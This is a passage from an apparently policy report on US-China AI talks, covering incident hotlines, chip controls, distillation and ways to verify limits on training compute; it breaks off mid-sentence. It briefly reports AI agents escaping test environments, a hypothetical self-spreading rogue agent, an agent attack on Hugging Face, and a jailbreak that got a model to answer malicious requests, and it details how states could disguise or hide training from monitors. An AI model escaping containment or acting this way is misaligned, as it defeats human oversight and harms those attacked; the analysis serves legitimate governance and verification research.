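| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, but the Chinese text uses the ordinary term for AI. The difference is harmless in a title, but a similar difference over the word "incident" could leave one side expecting a warning that the other did not think it had to give.

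As of early December, there were no reports that the November exchange had taken place. In October, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred a question about the date to another department, according to 北京日报's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due that month. The governments may have postponed it, met quietly or let the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen take its place.

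Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but does not mention an agreement, so it is safer to treat Bessent's account as an American description of a conversation until Beijing confirms it. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

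### What an incident channel must specify

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American staff needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963, the American and Soviet governments signed a memorandum to set up a cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language and agreed to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. Operators tested the line every hour. The leaders first used it in a crisis during the Six-Day War in June 1967.

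The memorandum did not list the events that required a message, and hardly needed to, because leaders would learn of a nuclear crisis anyway. An AI incident is more likely to begin inside a company, where staff may take days to understand it and may prefer to keep it quiet. The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model for AI incidents. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. In 1987 they added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange routine notices around the clock.

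| Question | The 1963 hotline | A possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which events count? | Whatever the leaders chose to raise | An AI system that is out of control and may reach the other country, the theft of a model that could help build weapons, or an AI error that could look like a military attack |
| Who calls whom? | One head of government to the other | Duty officers at two named offices, each with technical staff and a direct route to the leaders |
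| How fast? | Prompt delivery, with no deadline for sending | A first alert within an hour of the government learning of the incident, and a fuller report within 24 hours |
| What may a side withhold? | Anything | Model weights, design details and unrepaired security flaws, but not the incident itself, the systems at risk or whether the danger continues |

People close to the Chinese side have raised much the same questions. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the channel needs rules on which events to report, how soon, what to share and what happens if a side fails to report. It attributed the lack of detail in September to a shortage of time. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff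 the channel or what would follow an alert.

The threshold for an alert should exclude minor events. AI agents break out of test environments fairly often, and if each escape triggered an alert, duty officers would learn to ignore the alerts. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would have deserved an alert if the target had been in China. The governments could share reports of less urgent cases once a month, which would also help them adjust the threshold.

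A deadline for governments to warn each other achieves little if companies report to them late. California's usual 15-day deadline would be far too slow, and developers there report to the state, not the federal government. A rogue agent that controlled ten computers and doubled that number every three hours would control 160 after 12 hours and 2,560 after a day. Before the United States could reliably promise China a warning within an hour, it would need a federal requirement that companies report within hours. China's cybersecurity rules already require reports within hours, though a model could misbehave inside a laboratory without triggering them.

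Governments also have reasons to stay silent, since a warning reveals a weakness and may invite blame or lawsuits. The agreement could state that a warning is not an admission of legal responsibility. A state could also launch a cyberattack and falsely blame a rogue agent. A warning would be more credible if it came with technical evidence, such as the network addresses the agent was using, and an offer to help shut the agent down.

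A crisis channel also works only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular tests and a duty to acknowledge every message would at least reveal a broken channel before a crisis. The two militaries are also due to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The AI channel should connect to the militaries' crisis communication system, since it may be unclear at first whether an attack came from a soldier, a criminal or an AI system.

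### From incident notices to limits on training

Some subjects require each side only to share information, while others require it to give up an advantage. The subjects below are listed from easiest to hardest, based on a judgement of how much the parties would have to give up on each.

| Subject | Why both might agree | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack | Definitions, and the temptation to hide failures |
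| Human control of major military decisions | Neither wants a machine to start a war | Almost impossible to check |
| Keeping dangerous models from terrorists | Both are possible targets | China's reliance on open-weight models |
| Shared safety tests | Common results would make each side's claims easier to judge | Results reveal capabilities, and the questions may be dangerous |
| Limits on AI that builds AI | Neither wants to lose control of its own models | The work happens inside companies and looks like ordinary software development |
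| Limits on training | Both gain time for safety research | Inspections, and a dispute over who gains from the limit |

Bessent has said future talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in 2004 with the votes of the United States and China, is a precedent. It requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. An AI version would burden China more, because its companies win users abroad by publishing their models' weights. A narrow rule might have developers test whether a model can help with biological weapons before they publish its weights, and withhold only the models that fail.

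In his Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Bessent has also offered to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, though without any commitment to slow down. Officials could begin by comparing methods on old open-weight models, which both sides can already download. This would show whether their tests agree without exposing an unreleased model or dangerous test questions.

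The form of a limit on AI training affects which country benefits. Suppose China is seven months behind the United States. If both countries halve their speed, China needs 14 months to reach the present American level, so the American lead doubles from seven months to 14. If both accept a fixed cap at the present American level, China catches up. The United States therefore has a reason to prefer a speed limit, and China has a reason to prefer a cap, even if both care equally about safety.

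### Do chip controls help bargaining?

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that China was ordering few because it was trying to build its own. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved.

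Members of Congress want to go further, but the present Congress has only until 3 January to pass these bills.

| Bill | Main rule | Effect on negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress could block exports of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can block arms sales | The president could no longer be sure of delivering chips promised in a deal |
| Remote Access Security Act | Export controls would clearly cover chips that foreign customers use over the internet | It would close a gap in the controls, and make them harder for a president to trade away if Congress insists on them |
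| Chip Security Act | Exported chips would need a way to confirm their location | The same technology might later help to verify an agreement |

One argument for chip controls is that they give the United States leverage, because a country negotiates when it is behind. Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be AI talks if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Amodei wants controls to continue alongside talks. A longer lead gives American companies more room to slow down, and having fewer chips makes China less likely to win by rushing. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for limits it could verify.

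The argument against export controls is that they make Beijing less willing to trust any American proposal. If Chinese leaders believe the United States wants to keep China permanently behind, they will see a joint slowdown as another way to do that. In terms of the two-company example, controls can reduce the advantage of going fast, but they can also reduce R, the value China puts on an American success. A fall in R from 40 to 10 would turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which would leave Washington with less to offer and inspectors with a less familiar supply chain to follow.

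The record so far supports neither side fully. Controls have not prevented talks, since Xi called for cooperation on AI safety three days after the Commerce Department tightened them. But there is no sign that the controls have won any concessions, because the two governments left them out of the September discussions. A control gives leverage only if the other side knows what would get it lifted. The United States could keep the controls that protect its military advantage and name a smaller group that it would relax in exchange for inspections, such as limits on a particular chip. The weak demand for the H200 suggests that this offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve.

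Controls on supply chains can also push other countries into rival camps. After the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries in November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" circles but did not threaten the coming summit (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

### The distillation dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a memo, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In September three American security agencies made a similar accusation against six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

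The two governments disagree about whether distilling American models is wrong. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but American companies' terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

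The volume of data cannot settle that disagreement. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of a 20-trillion-token training set. But developers use such data late in training to teach reasoning and tool use, where a small amount of good material can have a large effect. A wider gap after a crackdown on distillation would not settle it either, because export controls also hold Chinese developers back.

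Distillation ties Chinese progress partly to American progress, which makes it less risky for American companies to slow down first. But developers can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, so distillation spreads dangerous capabilities faster than careful companies intend. The two countries could cooperate against fraudulent accounts without settling whether distillation is theft, because criminals also use such accounts. The United States would probably also have to give Chinese researchers lawful access to American models for safety testing.

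### How careful Chinese developers are

The evidence is mixed for the assumption, common among critics of a joint slowdown, that Chinese companies ignore safety. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry association in December 2024, promising to test their models and maintain safety teams. In July 2025 the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk framework with "red lines" for unacceptable dangers and "yellow lines" for early warning. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments but was not among the 12 companies that METR counted as having published a framework by late 2025.

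Outside assessments have been less encouraging. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI works for a government that competes with China, and the model is now old, but the difference is too large to dismiss. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gave DeepSeek and Z.ai a D for their safety practices. The American companies Meta and xAI also received a D, and no company did better than a C+.

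Moonshot has since given a clearer example of a company giving up some capability for safety. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so others can train the missing knowledge back in. Removing data still protects an open-weight model better than teaching it to refuse, since users can often undo refusals with a little extra training. American and Chinese testers could usefully compare how much effort it takes to restore the lost ability.

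### Talks among scientists

Unofficial meetings let people discuss ideas that their governments are not ready to propose. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists discussed how to verify a nuclear test ban at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. The closest equivalent in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose conveners include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists called for several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Another group met in Shanghai in July 2025 and warned that people could lose control of advanced systems.

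These statements show that experts in both countries take similar dangers seriously, but the participants chose to attend and cannot commit their governments. The wording is also unclear in hard cases. For example, Claude now leads part of Anthropic's research under human supervision, and the scientists' rule does not settle whether a person must approve each step or only the project as a whole.

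The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants have worked on a shared glossary, because the same term can mean different things to American and Chinese officials. Brookings also hosted a discussion in October 2026 on practical steps for the new official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Such a group could draft a definition of an AI incident and test it on past cases, such as the Hugging Face attack, before officials have to use it in an emergency.

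## Checking compliance between rival states

Suppose the United States and China agree that no country may carry out an undeclared training run of more than 10²⁵ operations. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of that size takes about 290,000 chip-days, so 10,000 advanced chips could finish it in a month and 800 in a year. A state could break the rule by training secretly on declared chips, moving declared chips to a secret site, or using chips it never declared, and no single method reliably detects all three.

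| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and sales records | Chips with no known owner | Customers, including military ones | Partial estimates exist, but a shared register is only proposed |
| Location checks | Declared chips that have moved | Where data centres are | Prototype software |
| Data-centre inspection | Missing, extra or altered chips | Layout and equipment | Routine at nuclear sites, only proposed for AI |
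| Satellite images | Large data centres | Only what is visible from above | Exists |
| Electricity records | Sites with a large, steady load | Customers' use of power | Utilities use them against theft, but their use against hidden AI sites is only proposed |
| Power meters in data centres | Training disguised as other work | The rough pattern of the owner's work | Laboratory tests and simulations |
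| Chip logs and partial re-running | False accounts of a training run | Models, data and methods, unless a secure facility shields them | Parts exist as research prototypes |
| Security features on chips | Which programs and models a chip ran | The same | On sale, but probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Results of undeclared work leaving a data centre | Traffic, in coded form | Designs only |
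| Intelligence | Potentially any violation | The spying state's sources, if it shows its evidence | Exists |
| Informants and interviews | Whatever staff know | Other secrets that staff know | Exists in other fields |

### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, combined several of these methods into the first full scheme. Chinchilla was a language model from Google's DeepMind. The scheme works as follows:

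1. Governments record every AI chip when it leaves the factory and keep track of its owner from then on.
2. At random moments, software built into the chip copies the part of the model in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash, a short code calculated from the copy that would no longer match if anyone altered it.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and regular checkpoints, and gives inspectors a hash of it.
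4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. The owner brings the transcript to a computing facility that both sides trust. The facility repeats a few short stretches of the training and checks that each one leads to roughly the next checkpoint.

A genuine training transcript shows how large the run was and what data went into it. Inspectors don't have to find every chip that took part, because the copy from a single chip can expose the whole run. They also don't have to repeat all the training, which would take as much computing power as the original run. Any training they do repeat will match only approximately, because small variations in the hardware make even identical runs diverge.

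The last step is the weakest, because a cheat could invent a transcript. Researchers had already fooled earlier versions of this test, and Shavit left a secure version as an open problem. Making the owner submit a hash of the data and settings before training begins is a partial defence, since nobody can know then what the chips will later record. Inspectors must also distinguish training from the climate models and other scientific work that run on AI chips. Shavit would exempt some chips until inspectors can do this reliably, but a state could train on the exempt chips.

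### What random checks can find

Suppose a state has diverted 1% of its declared chips to a secret site. If an inspector picks a serial number at random and asks to see the chip, there is a 99% chance that it is where it should be. The chance that 300 such checks all find nothing wrong is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors who make 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

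The same 300 checks are enough to detect a 1% diversion whether the state has declared 100,000 chips or 10 million. But 1% of 10 million is 100,000 chips, with which the state could break the rule in three days. With 10,000 chips, or 0.1%, it would need about a month, and finding the diversion would take about 3,000 checks. If the state used only 800 chips and trained for a year, finding them would take about 37,000. A state gains little by stretching out the run, because 3,000 checks a month add up to 36,000 a year, close to the number needed.

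Shavit's own estimate is higher, at about 232,000 chip checks a year to catch a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. It assumes future chips about seven times as fast, so a violation needs fewer chips. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the checks would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 inspectors in 2021.

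Inspectors would have to choose which chips to check and give little notice, or the state could return missing chips before the inspection. Location checks could cover more chips between visits. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat could not speed up the reply, only delay it, which would make the chip seem farther away. Nvidia has demonstrated optional software for locating its chips, though states do not yet use such checks on each other. Inspectors would still have to visit some sites, because a thief who extracts a chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place.

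None of this reveals chips that a state never declared. Inspectors pick chips from the state's list, so they can't pick one that isn't on it. A state that accurately listed 10 million chips and kept another million secret would pass whether inspectors made 300 checks or 300,000.

### How large a hidden stock would matter

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Most of these may belong to small firms with nothing to hide, but the figure is a rough upper limit on the number hidden.

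| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1 million | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

These times assume that the chips work together without any loss of efficiency, which favours the cheat, especially in the last row.

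About 800 hidden chips could exceed the limit of 10²⁵ operations within a year. That is one in 25,000 of the world's chips, while about one in 20 may be unaccounted for. Exceeding a limit of 10²⁷ in the same time would take about 80,000 chips, or one in 250.

Counting new chips is much easier than tracing old ones, because so few factories make chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this kind of monitoring to work even with low limits. If governments tracked every new chip, an old hidden stock would gradually wear out and become obsolete. Owners would also have to prove that they had destroyed chips they reported as broken. Otherwise, if 1% of 20 million chips failed each year, false reports could hide up to 200,000 chips a year.

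### Small clusters and distributed training

Critics of verification point out that a state could cheat without a large, visible data centre. Satellites can recognise large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable above about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100 chips use. They rely on one test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

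A site is harder to find if a state deliberately hides it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which could break the example rule in three days to a month. Intelligence agencies may be able to find sites that public researchers would miss, but nobody outside the agencies knows how small a site they can detect.

A cluster of a hundred chips would need about eight years to reach 10²⁵ operations, but distributed training can combine many small clusters. Each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally, so the sites do not need very fast connections. If this caused little loss of efficiency, 50 sites with 16 chips each could reach 10²⁵ operations in a year and break the rule.

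*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) proposes looking for such sites in electricity data. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 average American households. A site with its own meter would stand out, because most businesses use much less power at night. Utilities have found loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power flowing into parts of its grid with the amounts on customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

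A cheat could instead put the chips in a factory or large office building, where the extra power use would be less noticeable. Parshall calculates that in many scenarios inspectors would have to visit around 30,000 buildings a year in the United States to have a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a secret network. The federal workplace safety agency already carries out about that many inspections. Hiding all the chips at a single site would be harder. Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁷ operations over two years would take about 20,000 H100s, and that only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to conceal them.

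Splitting a project into more sites also gives inspectors more chances to discover it. If they have a 5% chance of finding any given site within a year, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one of 50. They could then trace that site's network traffic to the others.

Electricity records are better suited to a government policing its own companies than to one state checking another. A government with a secret project could falsify its utilities' records or generate power off the grid. Parshall's analysis doesn't cover these possibilities. The United States would need its own meters on the Chinese grid, or other evidence that the Chinese records were genuine, and China would need the same in the United States.

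### Checking what declared chips do

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps, which record data passing between chips or servers
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

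Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, with the others as backup. But a layer cannot do this if it leaves any way to cheat undetected. For example, if it can check declared data centres perfectly but cannot find hidden ones, a state that wants to cheat will train in a hidden one.

Some AI chips already have the most direct of these tools, a feature called confidential computing. It lets them process data that the operator cannot read, and sign a certificate showing which program they ran. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. But chip makers did not design it to withstand a government that has the chip in its own laboratory. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its and AMD's versions of such technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware faults after a chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000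 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because they can be simple and can attach to existing equipment. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe one such device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It would sit between a data centre and the outside world and record a hash of everything that passes through. An auditor could later pick hashes at random and require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check whether the declared work produced it.

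The device would make it difficult to send a secretly trained model out of the data centre over the network, but it would not stop the training itself. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a disk. Nobody has built the device yet. A related family of designs, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), would attach secure devices directly to AI chips and could block forbidden work as well as record it.

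#### Can training pass for ordinary use?

The operator of a data centre could claim to be answering users' questions while training a model instead. Inspectors can look for the difference in the data centre's power use. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering many unrelated requests does not usually produce this rhythm.

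In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether a chip's power use reveals what kind of computing it is doing. They made 930 five-second recordings of the power used by one Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their detector distinguished training, ordinary use of AI and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then disguised training in four ways, and an improved detector still identified at least 99% of the training recordings for three of the four.

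An inspector would more likely have a meter on a whole building than on each chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). When the operator did not try to hide the training, the researchers' method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, an honest data centre tested every five minutes would trigger about three false alarms a day.

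Combining a full day of measurements works better. The most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each training step, hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations. Over a day, the method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%, so a state would need roughly two to four times as many chips or as much time.

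These results are encouraging, but one study used a single chip and the other used simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues note that their method detects a regular rhythm, which other kinds of computing can also produce. An alarm would be a reason to inspect the owner's records but would not by itself prove a violation.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and ordinary use may also become harder to tell apart as developers rely more on computation after the main training run. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers. Inspectors could respond by accounting for all the work that declared chips do, whatever its purpose. They would estimate the total from power use, compare it with the owner's records and re-run a random sample of the work. Small discrepancies would still be hard to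 interpret. If measurements were accurate to within 5% in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the work of 5,000 chips could go undetected, which would be enough to break the rule in two months.

Even a perfect check on training would miss the use of finished models for AI research, so verifying compliance with limits on that use would require records of what the models were doing.

### Informants, interviews and intelligence

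Large AI projects involve many people, and any of them might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them would report it.

People are not independent in this way. A government can choose loyal staff, watch them and threaten their families. It can also keep the group small, and with 30 people the chance falls to 26%. As AI does more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, but it will still need some to build and maintain its data centre.

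Inspectors could make reporting safer by meeting all relevant employees regularly and in private, so that an informant does not have to ask for a meeting. Interviews can also reveal inconsistent stories even when nobody intends to inform. Both methods are relatively cheap and need no new technology, but their reliability is unknown. Limiting the questions to an agreed list would help protect other secrets.

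National intelligence services can monitor another state without its cooperation. The IAEA has often learned about nuclear violations from its member states rather than from its own inspections. However, a government that presents such evidence may endanger its sources, and if it keeps the details secret, other countries may not believe its claims.

### Keeping secrets during an inspection

States may refuse inspections of their data centres even if they intend to comply with an agreement, because a rival could use the access to copy model weights or learn about military or intelligence work that may also be done there. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and proposes a neutral data centre that both sides build, guard and inspect.

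Suppose China wants to show that a model was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Chinese data centre would first produce hashes of the code, data and weights. China would then send the encrypted originals to a neutral facility, and the United States would send its tests. The facility would check that the originals matched the hashes, run the tests and release only the result. The United States would learn whether the model had passed but would not see the weights, and China would not see the test questions.

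Both sides would have to trust the equipment, and either might suspect the other of building in a hidden transmitter. Harack and colleagues suggest making the monitoring devices simple enough to produce on older manufacturing lines, where both sides could watch. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, an optical splitter copies the signal without electronics that both sides would have to trust, so the owner can see everything the device sends to the inspector.

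This is a good answer in principle for commercial data centres, but it is less convincing for military ones, where even the location and the amount of activity may be secret. Harack and colleagues recommend that states keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors have less reason to go near that equipment. If states insist on exempting military computing, the exemption must cover fewer chips than are needed to break the rule, which for a limit of 10²⁵ operations is very few.

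### How nuclear safeguards compare

The IAEA faces a similar problem, because the same technology can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency's detection goals depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon.

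| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Significant amount | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | No agreed figure; 800 chips could break the example rule in a year |
| How the amount changes | Hardly at all, because it depends on physics | It falls as chips and algorithms improve |
| Time allowed for detection | One month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, one year for low-enriched uranium | No agreed figure; 10,000 chips need 29 days and 100,000 need three |
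| Physical traces | Radioactive particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth | Heat and power use, much like those of other computing |
| What remains after a violation | Material that inspectors may be able to find and remove | A model that anyone with access can copy |

The time allowed for detection determines how often inspectors must visit. If they came every three months, a state could take about 3,200 declared chips, use them for a run of 10²⁵ operations and return them before the next visit. With monthly visits, it would need nearly 10,000 chips. Location checks between visits and chip logs that record gaps in activity would make this harder.

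Inspectors can count chips exactly, using serial numbers to tell whether any are missing. This is one advantage chips have over nuclear material, which has to be measured. At a plant that processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% could leave 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, unaccounted for even if nobody cheated.

Iraq showed the danger of checking only what a state declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material while the government pursued a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. In response, the agency's member states drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. An AI agreement would need such access from the beginning. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements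 and found that they focused more on monitoring known facilities than on finding hidden ones.

### How long preparation would take

Researchers have published several estimates, most of which assume that governments make verification a priority. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) distinguishes between minimal and robust versions of verification methods.

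| What has to be ready | Published estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Possible at short notice | Baker and colleagues |
| Minimal versions of verification methods | Months | Scher and Thiergart |
| A demonstration of the network device | A few months' work for a small team of engineers | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Devices outside the chip, designed and installed | Perhaps as little as several months | Harack and colleagues |
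| Robust versions of verification methods | A few years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New security features in a meaningful share of AI chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |
| Verifiable rules for computing in data centres | Not possible in 2025, but possible after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

The estimates of several months look optimistic for a system that two hostile governments would have to trust. Precise measurements might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Experts would then need time to try to defeat the system. AI can now do much of the programming, but the project would still need factories, site visits and negotiations.

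Baker and colleagues found that the main research challenges in verifying compliance were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. They identified $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) in 2024, less than the price of 150 Nvidia H100 chips.

An agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely mostly on chip records, satellites, inspectors, informants and intelligence gathering. Governments could use these methods to check compliance with a limit of around 10²⁷ operations much more reliably than with one of 10²⁵, but a well-hidden site with 100,000 chips could still exceed the higher limit in less than a year. Governments could lower the limit as better methods became available.

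Rival states can start recording who buys new chips before they reach an agreement, and the number of chips that could be hidden grows while they wait. If factories make ten million AI chips in a year and nobody records where 1% of them go, that number grows by 100,000.

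## Giving parties reasons to join and stay

Even good inspectors find a violation only after it has begun, so an agreement has to make cheating unattractive to a party that expects to hide it for a while. It must also offer benefits to parties that could stay outside.

### How future dealings restrain cheating

In the two-company example, suppose neither company puts any value on its rival's success (R = 0). Each gets 47.5 if both are careful and 32.5 if both race. A company that races against a careful rival gets 52, so cheating gains it 4.5 in a single round. But frontier companies release one model after another, so a company that cheats on one release will face the same rivals on the next.

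Suppose the companies play this game every period. Each stays careful until it discovers that the other has cheated, then races in every period after that. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a company gives to the next period's payoff compared with this one's. δ is low if the company is impatient or thinks the competition may soon end.

A company that never cheats gets 47.5 + 47.5δ + 47.5δ² and so on, which adds up to 47.5 ÷ (1 − δ). One that cheats and keeps it hidden for k periods gets 52 in each of them and 32.5 in every later period. Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that restraint pays if

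47.5 ≥ 52 × (1 − δᵏ) + 32.5 × δᵏ.

This simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 4.5 ÷ 19.5, or about 0.23.

| Periods until discovery | Lowest weight that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.885 |

Suppose a company would value future payoffs as much as present ones, except that it sees a 20% chance each period that the competition will end. It then gives the next period's payoffs a weight of 0.8 relative to this period's. It would keep an agreement whose inspectors find violations within four periods, but break one whose inspectors take 12 periods.

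These figures assume that the companies carry on after a disaster. If a disaster ended the game for everyone, the lowest weight with discovery after one period would fall to about 0.16, because restraint would also make the companies more likely to have a future.

### When one side can win first

The threat of future racing fails if a cheat can win outright before its rival finds out. Suppose a hidden violation has a probability w of producing a permanent lead, after which the winner earns 65 per period (100 multiplied by a fast winner's 65% chance of avoiding disaster). Restraint then pays only if

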